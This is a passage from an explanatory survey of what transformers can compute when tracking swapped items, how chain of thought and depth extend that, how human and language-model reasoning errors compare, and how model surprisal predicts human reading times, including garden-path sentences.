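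A circuit can combine neighbouring swaps instead of taking them one at a time. Together, the first two swaps move the cup in position 3 to position 1, the one in 5 to 3 and the one in 1 to 5, which gives CBEDA. The last two move the cup in position 4 to position 1, the one in 1 to 2 and the one in 2 to 4. Applying this second combined move to CBEDA gives DCEBA, as before. Neither combined move depends on the other, so a circuit can work out both in one round and join them in the next. Four swaps therefore need two rounds, 1,024 swaps need ten, and doubling the list adds one more. The number of rounds grows slowly but eventually exceeds any fixed number of layers.

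A theorem that David Barrington published in 1989 gives a reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the growth. It shows that the five-cup problem is *complete* for NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows like the logarithm of the input length. If constant-depth threshold circuits could follow the cups at every length, they could solve everything in NC¹, and TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024), which uses an example of swapped balls with the same structure, therefore states the limit conditionally. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the right order for every list in one pass.

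The same structure appears in less artificial tasks. Merrill and colleagues describe a story in which Alice, Bob and three friends trade coins, and a chess game recorded only by the squares each piece leaves and enters. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the board easier to follow, so the difficulty can depend on how the problem is written. *Debugging code world models* (2026) writes the swaps as a program with five variables to test models that predict what code will do.

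### Writing down the order

The transformer can overcome this obstacle if it can write down the current order after each swap, such as CBADE, then CBEDA. For each new line, it finds the last order it wrote and the next swap on the list, then exchanges two letters. Later swaps take no more layers than the first, so a fixed number of layers is enough for a list of any length, as long as the model can keep its place in the list.

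The same trick works for much more than cups. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that in most proofs about chain of thought, the transformer simulates a simple machine one step at a time, recording the machine's state and memory contents in the tokens it generates. How much computing power this adds depends on how many steps the transformer may write. The central results are in Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

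| Steps written for an input of n tokens | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Also every task of tracking a fixed, finite set of states, including the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
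| No limit | Any number | Anything a computer program can compute |

The results in the rows for n steps and for powers of n assume a slightly generalised version of the transformer's normalisation, and idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large model is probably impractical when the number of steps is a high power of n.

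Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that the gains continue between these rows. Once the budget is at least n steps, raising it even slightly, for example from n to n^1.01, lets transformers solve some problems that they couldn't solve with any fixed multiple of the smaller budget. The proof first uses known results about ordinary computers to show that raising the budget to its ninth power lets transformers solve more problems. If a small increase added nothing, one could pad inputs with blank symbols to show that the next small increase also added nothing, and so on up to the ninth power, which would contradict the first step. Unlike the limit on cup-tracking in one pass, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

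### More layers instead of more text

Adding layers also gets round the obstacle, because combining neighbouring swaps takes so few rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up, can track any fixed, finite set of states through n changes. The formula gives 29 layers for 64 swaps and 33 for 65, so it guarantees only up to 64 swaps for a 32-layer model. With 80 layers, as in the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the guaranteed length rises to 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding.) A model that must fail on some lengths could therefore still succeed on every list that anyone is likely to give it.

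The number of layers doesn't have to be fixed in advance. A *looped* or recurrent-depth transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly, and can use more repetitions for longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a number of loops proportional to log n is enough for the cups. A thousand swaps would take ten loops. This problem needs fewer loops than written steps, because letting the number of written steps grow only as log n adds nothing to what a transformer can do without writing. Looping still has limits. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that circuits can compute whatever a looped transformer can if their depth grows in proportion to the number of loops. Again assuming a standard conjecture, log n loops should not be enough to solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

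### What training finds

A proof that some setting of the weights solves a problem doesn't show that training will find it. In the 2024 study, Merrill and colleagues trained networks on three tasks, each with 60 possible states: shuffling five items, a combination of shuffling four items and counting in fives, and plain counting up to 60. A one-layer recurrent network learned all three at every length tested. Transformers needed more layers as the lists of shuffles got longer, even on the combined task, for which constant-depth circuits exist. The experiment doesn't show whether transformers can't represent those circuits or can represent them but training doesn't easily find them.

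Theory and training agreed more closely on the five-item task in Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper on depth. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of shuffles and recorded the longest lists each could handle with at least 95% accuracy, keeping the best run for each size. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their formula. Widening the network helped far less. At 6 layers, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles to that length.

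A match in the number of layers suggests that trained networks combine neighbouring shuffles as the proof does, but researchers have to examine the networks' internal activity to check. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on lists of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the objects' current order from the activity in each layer. They also copied activity from a run on one list into a run on another to see which parts of the activity determined the answer.

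The results fitted two methods. Some models combined neighbouring shuffles into longer and longer groups from layer to layer. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects, and then combined groups to find the rest. Sometimes two models learned different methods even though they differed only in the order of their training examples. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model applied one shuffle per layer, a method that would have run out of layers well before the hundredth shuffle.

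The models were almost perfect up to roughly the length of their training lists, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. Models that used the odd-or-even shortcut were generally less accurate on longer lists. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a language model usually reads a single event correctly but has trouble combining many of them. Li and colleagues caution that their test results are consistent with the two methods but do not prove that the models use exactly those. The models were also small and trained specially for this task, so whether large models follow the events of an ordinary story in the same way remains an open question.

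Looped transformers have a similar gap between what they can represent and what they learn. In theory, a looped transformer can run more loops on a longer problem. But *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that the theory doesn't describe what happens when a block runs for more loops than it was trained for, and cites earlier recurrent models that got worse when they ran too long.

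### A person with the same cups

Someone who watches the cups keeps the current order in mind and updates it after each swap, a process that Li and colleagues did not find in the models' layers. Most people can hold five letters in working memory, and the hundredth swap requires holding no more than the first. People fail because small slips accumulate. If a hypothetical person got each swap right 99% of the time and slips were independent, they would get through 100 swaps without a slip about 37% of the time, and through 200 about 13% of the time. We would expect people's accuracy to fall gradually with length, instead of staying near perfect and then collapsing around the length they had practised. On this task, the models that Li and colleagues trained would then differ from people in behaviour as well as in process.

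Pen and paper would help the person, and chain of thought helps the transformer, but partly for different reasons. Paper mainly protects the person's memory, since a written order doesn't fade and can be checked later. The person could keep updating the order without it, because nothing limits a brain to a fixed number of rounds. A transformer's main problem is a lack of rounds, since it already has direct access to every token of its input. Each token it writes gives it another pass through its layers, so chain of thought also lets it keep computing. Repeating the order under your breath as the cups move may be a closer analogue to chain of thought than taking notes.

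The analogy with paper holds better if we compare only what is written. A person and a transformer that both write the order after each swap go through the same intermediate states in the same sequence. At that level of description their processes match, if the transformer uses what it wrote. On a short list it might not, because it could have worked out the answer in one pass and written the steps without using them. On a list much too long for its layers, success would mean that it relied on the text, so the theory gives a reason to treat the written steps as part of the computation.

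Theorems about what transformers can compute reveal little about how they compute it. A complexity class is a set of problems, and a problem belongs to it regardless of the procedure used to solve it. The fixed number of layers does rule out one kind of resemblance to human thought, since a transformer can't make a thousand successive updates in one pass, as a patient person could over several minutes. But transformers and people could still work alike on tasks that take people only a few steps, such as recognising a familiar word.

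### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

In 2024 the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that nobody can feasibly build a system with human-like cognition by training it on human data. Their theorem concerns a learner that receives examples of situations paired with behaviour and has to find a program that behaves in the same way. Without further assumptions about the class of models, this learning problem is NP-hard, even if an approximation will do, according to a summary of a talk by van Rooij published by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which every known general method takes impractically long once the problem is big enough.

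In an abstract on the MathPsych website, van Rooij concluded that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". In her view, people who take them for models of the mind end up with an impoverished picture of human thinking. She and her colleagues would prefer to use AI as a source of formal tools for building theories of cognition.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that they hadn't proved their claim. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as people across most tasks.) Their informal argument is about human situations and behaviour, but their proof lets the pairs come from any source that a reasonably fast program could imitate, including sources unrelated to anything people do. Proving that learning is hard for arbitrary sources shows only that it is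 hard for some of them, and human behaviour may not be one of those. Similarly, finding a factor of a large number is hard in general but easy if the number is even.

This objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. People in similar situations often act alike, and speakers of a language share most of its grammar, so a learner could exploit many regularities in human behaviour. The proof would have to show that learning remains hard despite them, which requires a mathematical description of what is distinctive about human behaviour. Guerzhoy thinks there are fundamental barriers to a proof of this style. But he doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

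Even a repaired proof would cover less than the debate about AGI suggests. It would limit how well a trained system could reproduce human behaviour across all kinds of situations. It wouldn't apply to a system that solved equations or wrote software by its own methods, because that system wouldn't have to reproduce human behaviour.

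## Reasoning experiments that compare human and model errors

Psychologists have spent decades collecting problems that people get wrong in predictable ways. In the past few years, researchers have given many of these problems to language models to test whether the models' behaviour matches people's.

Equal scores can hide large differences between a person and a model. Each could solve 60 problems out of 100, with only 20 solved by both. Experimenters therefore also compare which problems are hard for each, which wrong answers each gives, and whether the same change of wording helps or hurts both. They often write new problems, because the famous ones and their solutions may be in a model's pretraining data.

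### Arguments with believable conclusions

If all students read, and some people who read write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays might all be people who aren't students. People often accept this invalid argument anyway. They are much less likely to accept it if we replace "write essays" with "are professors", even though the form of the argument stays the same.

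Psychologists call this a *content effect*, meaning that the subject of a problem changes how well people judge its logic. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave three kinds of newly written problems to people and to models that are now old, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. On arguments like the one about students, both people and models were more accurate when belief pointed towards the right answer. Both were especially prone to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion was believable. Even among problems of the same type, those that people got wrong more often tended to be harder for the models. The models also scored their top answer further above their second choice on problems that people answered quickly.

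A much easier task was completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models usually answered correctly, and content had no detectable effect on the accuracy of either.

The third task is named after the psychologist Peter Wason. The solver is given the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the solver must choose the two that could prove the rule false. The right choice is D and 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. People tend to choose D and 3, the two cards named in the rule. They do better with a familiar rule, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

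The models also did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was statistically uncertain in two of them. But they made different mistakes from people. People more often chose the two cards the rule mentions, or two cards that concern the same half of the rule. The models more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. Lampinen and colleagues thought this difference might indicate different processes, but they also found that scoring the models' answers another way brought some of the errors closer to human ones.

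The strongest recent models show much less of this bias. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 among the weaker ones.

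The large gaps are hard to interpret. Half of the arguments used invented words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues grouped the conclusions of these arguments with the unbelievable ones. Their totals imply that a model that always answered "incorrect" would be right on 78% of the problems where logic and belief agreed and on 26% of those where they conflicted. This 52-point gap would look like belief bias even though the model ignored the content. The tiny gaps among the top models are easier to trust, because some of those models judged validity perfectly.

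Engineers now treat the content effect, which models share with people, as a fault to remove. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition in judging such arguments, divides a system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is its content effect (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). A content effect of 10 therefore reduces the score to about 29% of the accuracy. One entry, described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), translates each argument into logical formulas and passes them to a theorem-proving program, which has no information about students or professors.

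### Intuitive errors that came and went

A rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. How much does the rice cooker cost? The right answer is $80, which makes the food processor $120. The tempting but wrong answer is $160, which comes from subtracting 40 from 200.

*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) tested language models on 150 new variants of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, and on 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. Early models such as GPT-1 mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor the tempting wrong one. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 86.7% of the reflection problems and the correct answer to 5.3%. ChatGPT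 answered 79.5% of all 200 questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 97% correctly.

GPT-3 could do the arithmetic, since it got all the price problems right when Hagendorff and Fabi reworded them to leave out the phrase "more than". They also used problems about a patch of moss that doubles in size each day, where it is tempting to think that the moss covers half the rock in half the time. GPT-3 got 98% of these right when the word "doubles" was left out. The wording that misleads people had also misled the model, which is a closer match than a shared wrong answer alone.

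But the match disappeared within a generation or two. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also transformers, so the basic design doesn't make these errors inevitable. Size, training data and post-training had all changed, and OpenAI published too little for outsiders to separate their effects. Hagendorff and Fabi suspected that the newer models had learned from examples of step-by-step reasoning. Asking GPT-3 to think step by step raised its score on the reflection problems to only 18%, but putting 45 solved examples in the prompt raised its score across all the tasks to 77.5%, close to ChatGPT's level.

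*Do Large Language Models reason like us?* compares people with about a dozen models on new versions of the reflection test and on the Linda problem, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Most of the models did either far better or far worse than people. The questions that people found hardest were not always the hardest for the models. When the researchers retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later, the scores had changed, sometimes for the worse, so such results may apply only to the version tested.

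### Choices without a right answer

Suppose someone gives you $1,000 and offers you either another $500 for certain or a coin toss for another $1,000. Most people take the $500. Now suppose they give you $2,000, but you must either lose $500 for certain or toss a coin and lose either $1,000 or nothing. Most people toss the coin. Yet in both cases the safe option leaves you with $1,500, and the coin toss leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Choosing differently in the two cases violates expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice.

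In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models this problem and 15 other classic ones, 100 times each. Six of the problems concern preferences and ten concern beliefs, such as how far to trust a small sample. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (wrong in the way most people are) or neither. On the coin tosses, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the human-like pair of choices all 100 times, while Llama 3 70B never did. For each model, the table shows the number of problems on which more than half of its answers fell into each class.

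| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

These models answered questions about preferences more like humans than their predecessors did, and questions about beliefs more rationally. This may be because a question about beliefs usually has a correct answer, which a more capable model is more likely to find. Preferring $500 to a gamble on a coin toss is neither right nor wrong, so greater capability need not change the answer. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings makes the models' preferences more human-like, but they did not test this.

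The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones. The prompts also stayed close to the published problems, which psychology books print with both the usual human answer and the rational one, so a model could have learned either from the text. In a further test of three of the preference problems, Bini and colleagues added a summary of research on human biases and told the models to avoid these mistakes. Rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like ones rose by about 20%. They attribute this to too much information, but describing human mistakes may also make a model more likely to continue the text with those mistakes.

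People and models sometimes react differently to help. When experimenters in a forecasting task told them what kind of statistical process had produced the numbers, people's bias stayed the same, but GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro became more biased.

### Rearranged alphabets and unlikely answers

The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of letter-string puzzle. In one such puzzle, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver must change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*. Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiar sequences. *Response* (2023) tested people and GPT-3 on altered versions and concluded that the results might not support the original claim. It used the human scores only to check that the new puzzles were fair, not as the standard for what counts as reasoning.

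Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that models could solve altered puzzles too. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later ran a larger comparison using made-up alphabets. In one alphabet, *b* and *u* trade places, so *b* comes after *t*. If the puzzle is to replace the last letter of *q r s t* with the next letter, the correct answer is *q r s b*, but a solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will write *q r s u*.

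On the simplest puzzles, people solved about as many with made-up alphabets as with the normal one, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75%, GPT-3 solved 49% and GPT-4 solved 45%. The models could usually name the next letter of a made-up alphabet when asked directly, so misreading the alphabet doesn't explain most of the failures. On the most complicated puzzles, both people and models did badly, and changing the alphabet made little difference for either.

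Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of digits with one entry missing. With the gap in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 solved 81% and people solved 72%. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 solved 48% and people solved 77%. Replacing the digits with other symbols made little difference to either GPT-4 or people. GPT-4's drop may be because a bottom-right gap comes at the end of the text, so filling it in only requires continuing the sequence. Filling in an earlier gap requires using entries that come after it, which may be easier for people because they can see the whole grid at once.

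These experiments used short prompts without chain of thought and did not test reasoning models, so they show how some older models solved puzzles in a single attempt, but not what current models can do. The method is still useful because changing a superficial feature of a problem can distinguish two solvers that scored the same on the original.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues chose their changes by considering how models learn. They argue that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One such task is decoding the rot-13 cipher, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "the cat" becomes "gur png". Someone who decodes one letter at a time should do equally well whether the result is an ordinary sentence or a string of unrelated words. The language models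 were more accurate when the decoded text was probable. People make similar slips when they read the word they expect instead of the one on the page, so the effect alone doesn't show that models are unlike people. But it suggests that the models were not simply applying the rule.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues tested whether the effect persists in OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained specifically for reasoning. The model did much better than earlier ones in many of their tests, but it still showed the same kinds of influence from likely text.

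### Three causes of a shared mistake

As with the child's 242, a model and a person may give the same wrong answer because both missed the same step, because the model learned the mistake from text, or because almost any solver would make that mistake on the task.

New problems rule out only the simplest kind of copying. GPT-3 can't have read the answer $160 in a discussion of that particular rice cooker, but it could have learned from many other pages that people tend to subtract in such cases. For content effects, Lampinen and colleagues suggest an alternative to copying. Most statements in daily life and in a model's training text are believable, so relying on believability may help people reason quickly and models predict text. People and models would then have developed the same habit separately because it helped both. Comparing their answers can't distinguish this from copying, but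 training models on different text might.

The difficulty of the task probably explains part of the agreement between people and models in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026). The study gave people and small models computer programs deliberately made hard to read, and measured whether both found the same tasks difficult. It used a correlation that is 1 when the order of difficulty is identical and 0 when there is no relation. Reasoning models had correlations with people of 0.30 to 0.47, while models trained for coding or for following instructions were near zero. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation but was not the most accurate model.

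This could mean that writing out steps makes a model work more like a person, but any step-by-step solver has more chances to make a mistake on a program that takes more steps to trace, however it handles each step. The correlations are also modest. Even at 0.47, the human order of difficulty accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the model's order.

To find a shared mechanism, researchers have to look inside the model. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, as summarised in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, did this for syllogisms and found reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on content but are entangled with the model's knowledge of the world. On that account, the model has the logic but its beliefs interfere, which resembles what happens in people. The evidence is still early, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes the mechanisms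 behind the bias as poorly understood.

### Performance and competence

Differences between human and model errors can also mislead. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should separate performance on a test from competence, the underlying ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, someone who can multiply may get a sum wrong because the room is noisy, or someone may give the right answer from memory without being able to multiply.

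Experimenters can easily underestimate a model if they prepare people for a task but not the model. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" must agree with "man", not "keys". *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a study in which early transformers did worse than chance on such sentences, while people generally did better. But the people had received instructions and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put two example sentences in the prompt, a small version of Chinchilla did at least as well as people, and a larger version outperformed people on almost all the sentence types.

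High scores can also overstate an ability. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows how a few coloured grids change, and the solver must change a new grid in the same way. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people, 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.

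The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, a person wrote the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini wrote a different rule: sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. Across the puzzles, the best models stated the intended idea considerably less often than people did. The written rules are reasonable evidence of how the models worked, because the answer followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases checked.

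When the models received images instead, as the people had, their scores fell to between 4% and 6%, or 29% for o3 when it could also write and run code. A substantial share of their rules still captured the intended idea, but the models failed to apply it. Judging by accuracy alone would overestimate human-like abstraction with text and underestimate it with images.

The text version also represented colours as the numbers 0 to 9, which have an order that colours in a picture don't, so only the models could have noticed a pattern in the colour numbers. Some of the difference in rules may therefore come from the difference in input.

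Millière and the philosopher Charles Rathkopf warn against assuming that human strategies are the only real competence. Beger and colleagues partly accept this, since they call unintended rules that fit the examples different from human abstraction, but not incorrect. A better objection to Gemini's rule is that it could fail if someone renumbered the colours, even though the puzzle would be the same. A strange rule that still worked after every such change would solve the puzzles as well as the human one, although it would still not be a process match.

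The same warning applies to Lappin's overall assessment. He concludes that models process both language and reasoning differently from people, and that on reasoning tasks they rely mainly on sophisticated pattern recognition instead of deep, general reasoning. His main evidence about reasoning is that models perform worse on unfamiliar problems. Much of this evidence comes from older models such as BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, and the planning study he cites did not test people. That study can show that the models generalised poorly, but not that people would have done better or made different errors.

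His case about language is stronger because it rests on direct comparisons. In one study he co-wrote, people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 when the sentences stood alone. Earlier work had found that people give less extreme ratings when a sentence follows other text. Pictures shown before a sentence hardly had this effect on people's ratings, but they did on the models'. The researchers suggest that people can ignore the picture, while a model keeps it as part of the input to everything that follows.

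## Using language models to predict human reading and choices

Researchers also use the probabilities a language model gives to words to predict how long readers will spend on each one, or train a model on records of past experiments to predict which button a participant will press. This tests behavioural match in more detail than comparing right and wrong answers, because the predictions also have to fit people's hesitations and habits.

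### Surprisal

Readers pass quickly over words they could have guessed and spend longer on unexpected ones. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | context)

Here p(word | context) is the probability of the word given the words before it. Each halving of the probability adds one bit of surprisal, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Surprisal is the pretraining loss in different units (a loss of 0.69 is 1 bit), so pretraining a language model means lowering the average surprisal of its training text.

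Surprisal theory explains why this number should predict reading time. It assumes that a reader partway through a sentence considers several interpretations, each with some probability, and that a word takes more effort to read the more it changes those probabilities. Suppose a reader gives one interpretation a probability of 15/16 and another 1/16, and the next word is impossible under the first and certain under the second. The word has a probability of 1/16, or a surprisal of 4 bits, and the reader has to raise the probability of the second interpretation from 1/16 to 1. If the two interpretations had been equally likely, the surprisal would have been 1 bit, and the reader would have had to raise that probability only from 1/2 to 1. In its usual form, the theory predicts that each extra bit adds the same number of milliseconds to reading time.

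Testing this requires a probability for every word. Oh and Linzen (2025) compare three ways to estimate these probabilities in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. Experimenters can ask people to continue "I purchased a..." and count the answers, but measuring the difference between two rare continuations would take many millions of participants. An n-gram model counts word sequences in a large collection of text, but it typically uses only the previous one to four words as context. A language model can use a much longer context and assigns a probability to every possible continuation.

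### Better predictors of text, worse predictors of readers

For some years, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. From around 2022, studies of larger models found the opposite. Oh and Linzen reproduced both trends with Pythia, a family of models that differ in size and amount of training. They measured how much each model's surprisals improved predictions of reading times that already used simpler information about the words. As the models got better at predicting text, the improvement first grew and then shrank. This happened both for people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story or article and for people whose eye movements were recorded as they read newspaper editorials. Earlier work by Oh and Schuler found that models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on up to 15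 trillion.

A possible cause is that large models have learned more facts than most readers know. Someone reading "Elvis Presley was born in the city of..." will expect "Tupelo" only if they know where he was born, and many people don't. A child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12 and forgets much of what they contained, while language models are trained on far more text and can sometimes memorise a passage after a handful of exposures. Oh and Linzen cite an analysis in which proper names were much less surprising to the models than reading times suggested they were to people, and the gap was wider for larger models. Another study found that training models on some text from biology and physics textbooks helped them predict how readers with that background would read, but training on too much of it made the predictions worse.

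The models may also retain the current text too well, since a transformer's access to earlier words doesn't fade as human memory does. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, recorded people's eye movements as they read a text for a second time. When the researchers gave the model the same history as the readers, by including the first reading in its context, surprisal fell almost to zero and no longer predicted reading times. Surprisal computed as if the text were new still predicted them.

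Several studies have found that language models predict human reading better when they give more weight to recent words or are given only the last few, although not every study has found this. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) fits this pattern, since n-gram models use only the last few words to predict the next one.

Oh and Linzen propose making language models less superhuman for this kind of research. Developers could train them on 100 million words or fewer, or reward them for spreading probability over similar words, such as the names of several plausible cities. They could also remove facts that most readers don't know, make earlier words in a text harder to retrieve, or return to recurrent networks, which have a fixed-size memory. Most of these changes would probably make the model worse at predicting text, but once a model predicts text better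 than people do, further improvement can make its behaviour less like theirs.

Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary. Most of it comes from ordinary texts, where nobody varied what readers knew or had to remember. Models trained on more data also differ from those trained on less in many ways besides the facts they store. Oh and Linzen suggest timing readers on sentences about real people and places, then asking whether they knew the facts. Even a successful repair might make a model match people only in behaviour. Current methods make words fade with age or frequency alone, which Oh and Linzen regard as a simplification of human memory.

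### Sentences that send readers back

In "The old man the boat", "the old" means old people and "man" is a verb meaning to crew, but readers at first take the sentence to be about an old man. Psycholinguists call this a *garden-path* sentence because it leads readers towards one structure but has another. According to surprisal theory, such sentences are hard to read entirely because the word that reveals the mistake is unexpected.

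*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a large set of difficult sentences. Participants pressed a button to reveal each word, so the time spent on each word combined several stages of reading. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead tracked the eye movements of 368 people reading the same sentences.

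One of the sentences was "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial." Most readers take the suspect to be the sender until they reach "deserves". A control version began "The suspect who was sent the file", which removes the ambiguity. The researchers compared how people read "deserves" and the word after it in the two versions.

The researchers used 409 sets of surprisal estimates from transformers and several other kinds of network, many of them from the same model at different stages of training. They measured how reading times rose with surprisal in ordinary sentences from news and novels, then applied that relationship to the difficult sentences. If surprisal explained all of the difficulty, the relationship should have predicted the extra reading time for those sentences.

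The table gives the extra reading time caused by the ambiguity, averaged over three types of garden-path sentence. The model columns show the prediction closest to the human figure.

| Measure | People, revealing word | Best model | People, next word | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the eyes then move forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often the eyes jump back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
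| Time before moving past the word, rereading included, when the eyes jump back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal's predictions were close when people kept reading, but in most cases they underestimated rereading by roughly a factor of ten or more. The close match in the first row is uncertain, because the human figure of 17 ms has a 95% interval of 6 to 27 ms. Surprisal also predicted too little slowing in sentences like the one about the suspect, where the word after "deserves" took people 33 ms longer even when they read on, three times GPT-2's prediction of 11 ms.

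Timkey and colleagues tested whether garden-path sentences could be slow to read because reading time rises faster than linearly with surprisal, so that very surprising words take disproportionately longer. They compared words with the same surprisal in ordinary and garden-path sentences. When people looked back after words of 12 to 15 bits, they spent an average of 802 ms before moving on in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences. No curve based on surprisal alone can fit both averages, because it would predict the same time for both.

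Larger models and models trained for longer predicted even smaller garden-path effects. Oh and Linzen, who were both on the team, had suggested that language models process such sentences easily because they can track several structures at once. But some of the networks in the new study could track only one structure and others as many as 1,000, and the number made no real difference. Two models that randomly forgot earlier words also underestimated the rereading. Limiting memory may help models predict how people read ordinary text, but the existing ways of doing it don't account for the extra difficulty of garden-path sentences.

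Timkey and colleagues conclude that prediction explains the routine part of reading, and that people use a separate, effortful process when they notice that they have misunderstood a sentence's structure. Rereading also seems to have a purpose. In *Readers make targeted regressions to plausible errors*, Clark, Levy and Gibson (2026) used sentences that seem normal until a late word suggests that an earlier one was a mistake. They found that readers' eyes tended to go back to the places where the mistake could be.

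The study tests whether surprisal, a single number for each word, can explain human reading, so it can't show everything a transformer does with a difficult sentence. The transformer's design suggests one difference from human readers, who can reread. Tokens never draw on later ones, so the vectors computed for "sent" stay the same after "deserves" arrives. The model can combine those vectors differently at later positions, but it can't process "sent" again in light of what followed. A model with a chain of thought could write the sentence out again and analyse the copy, which would be closer to rereading, but this study did not test that.

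### Centaur

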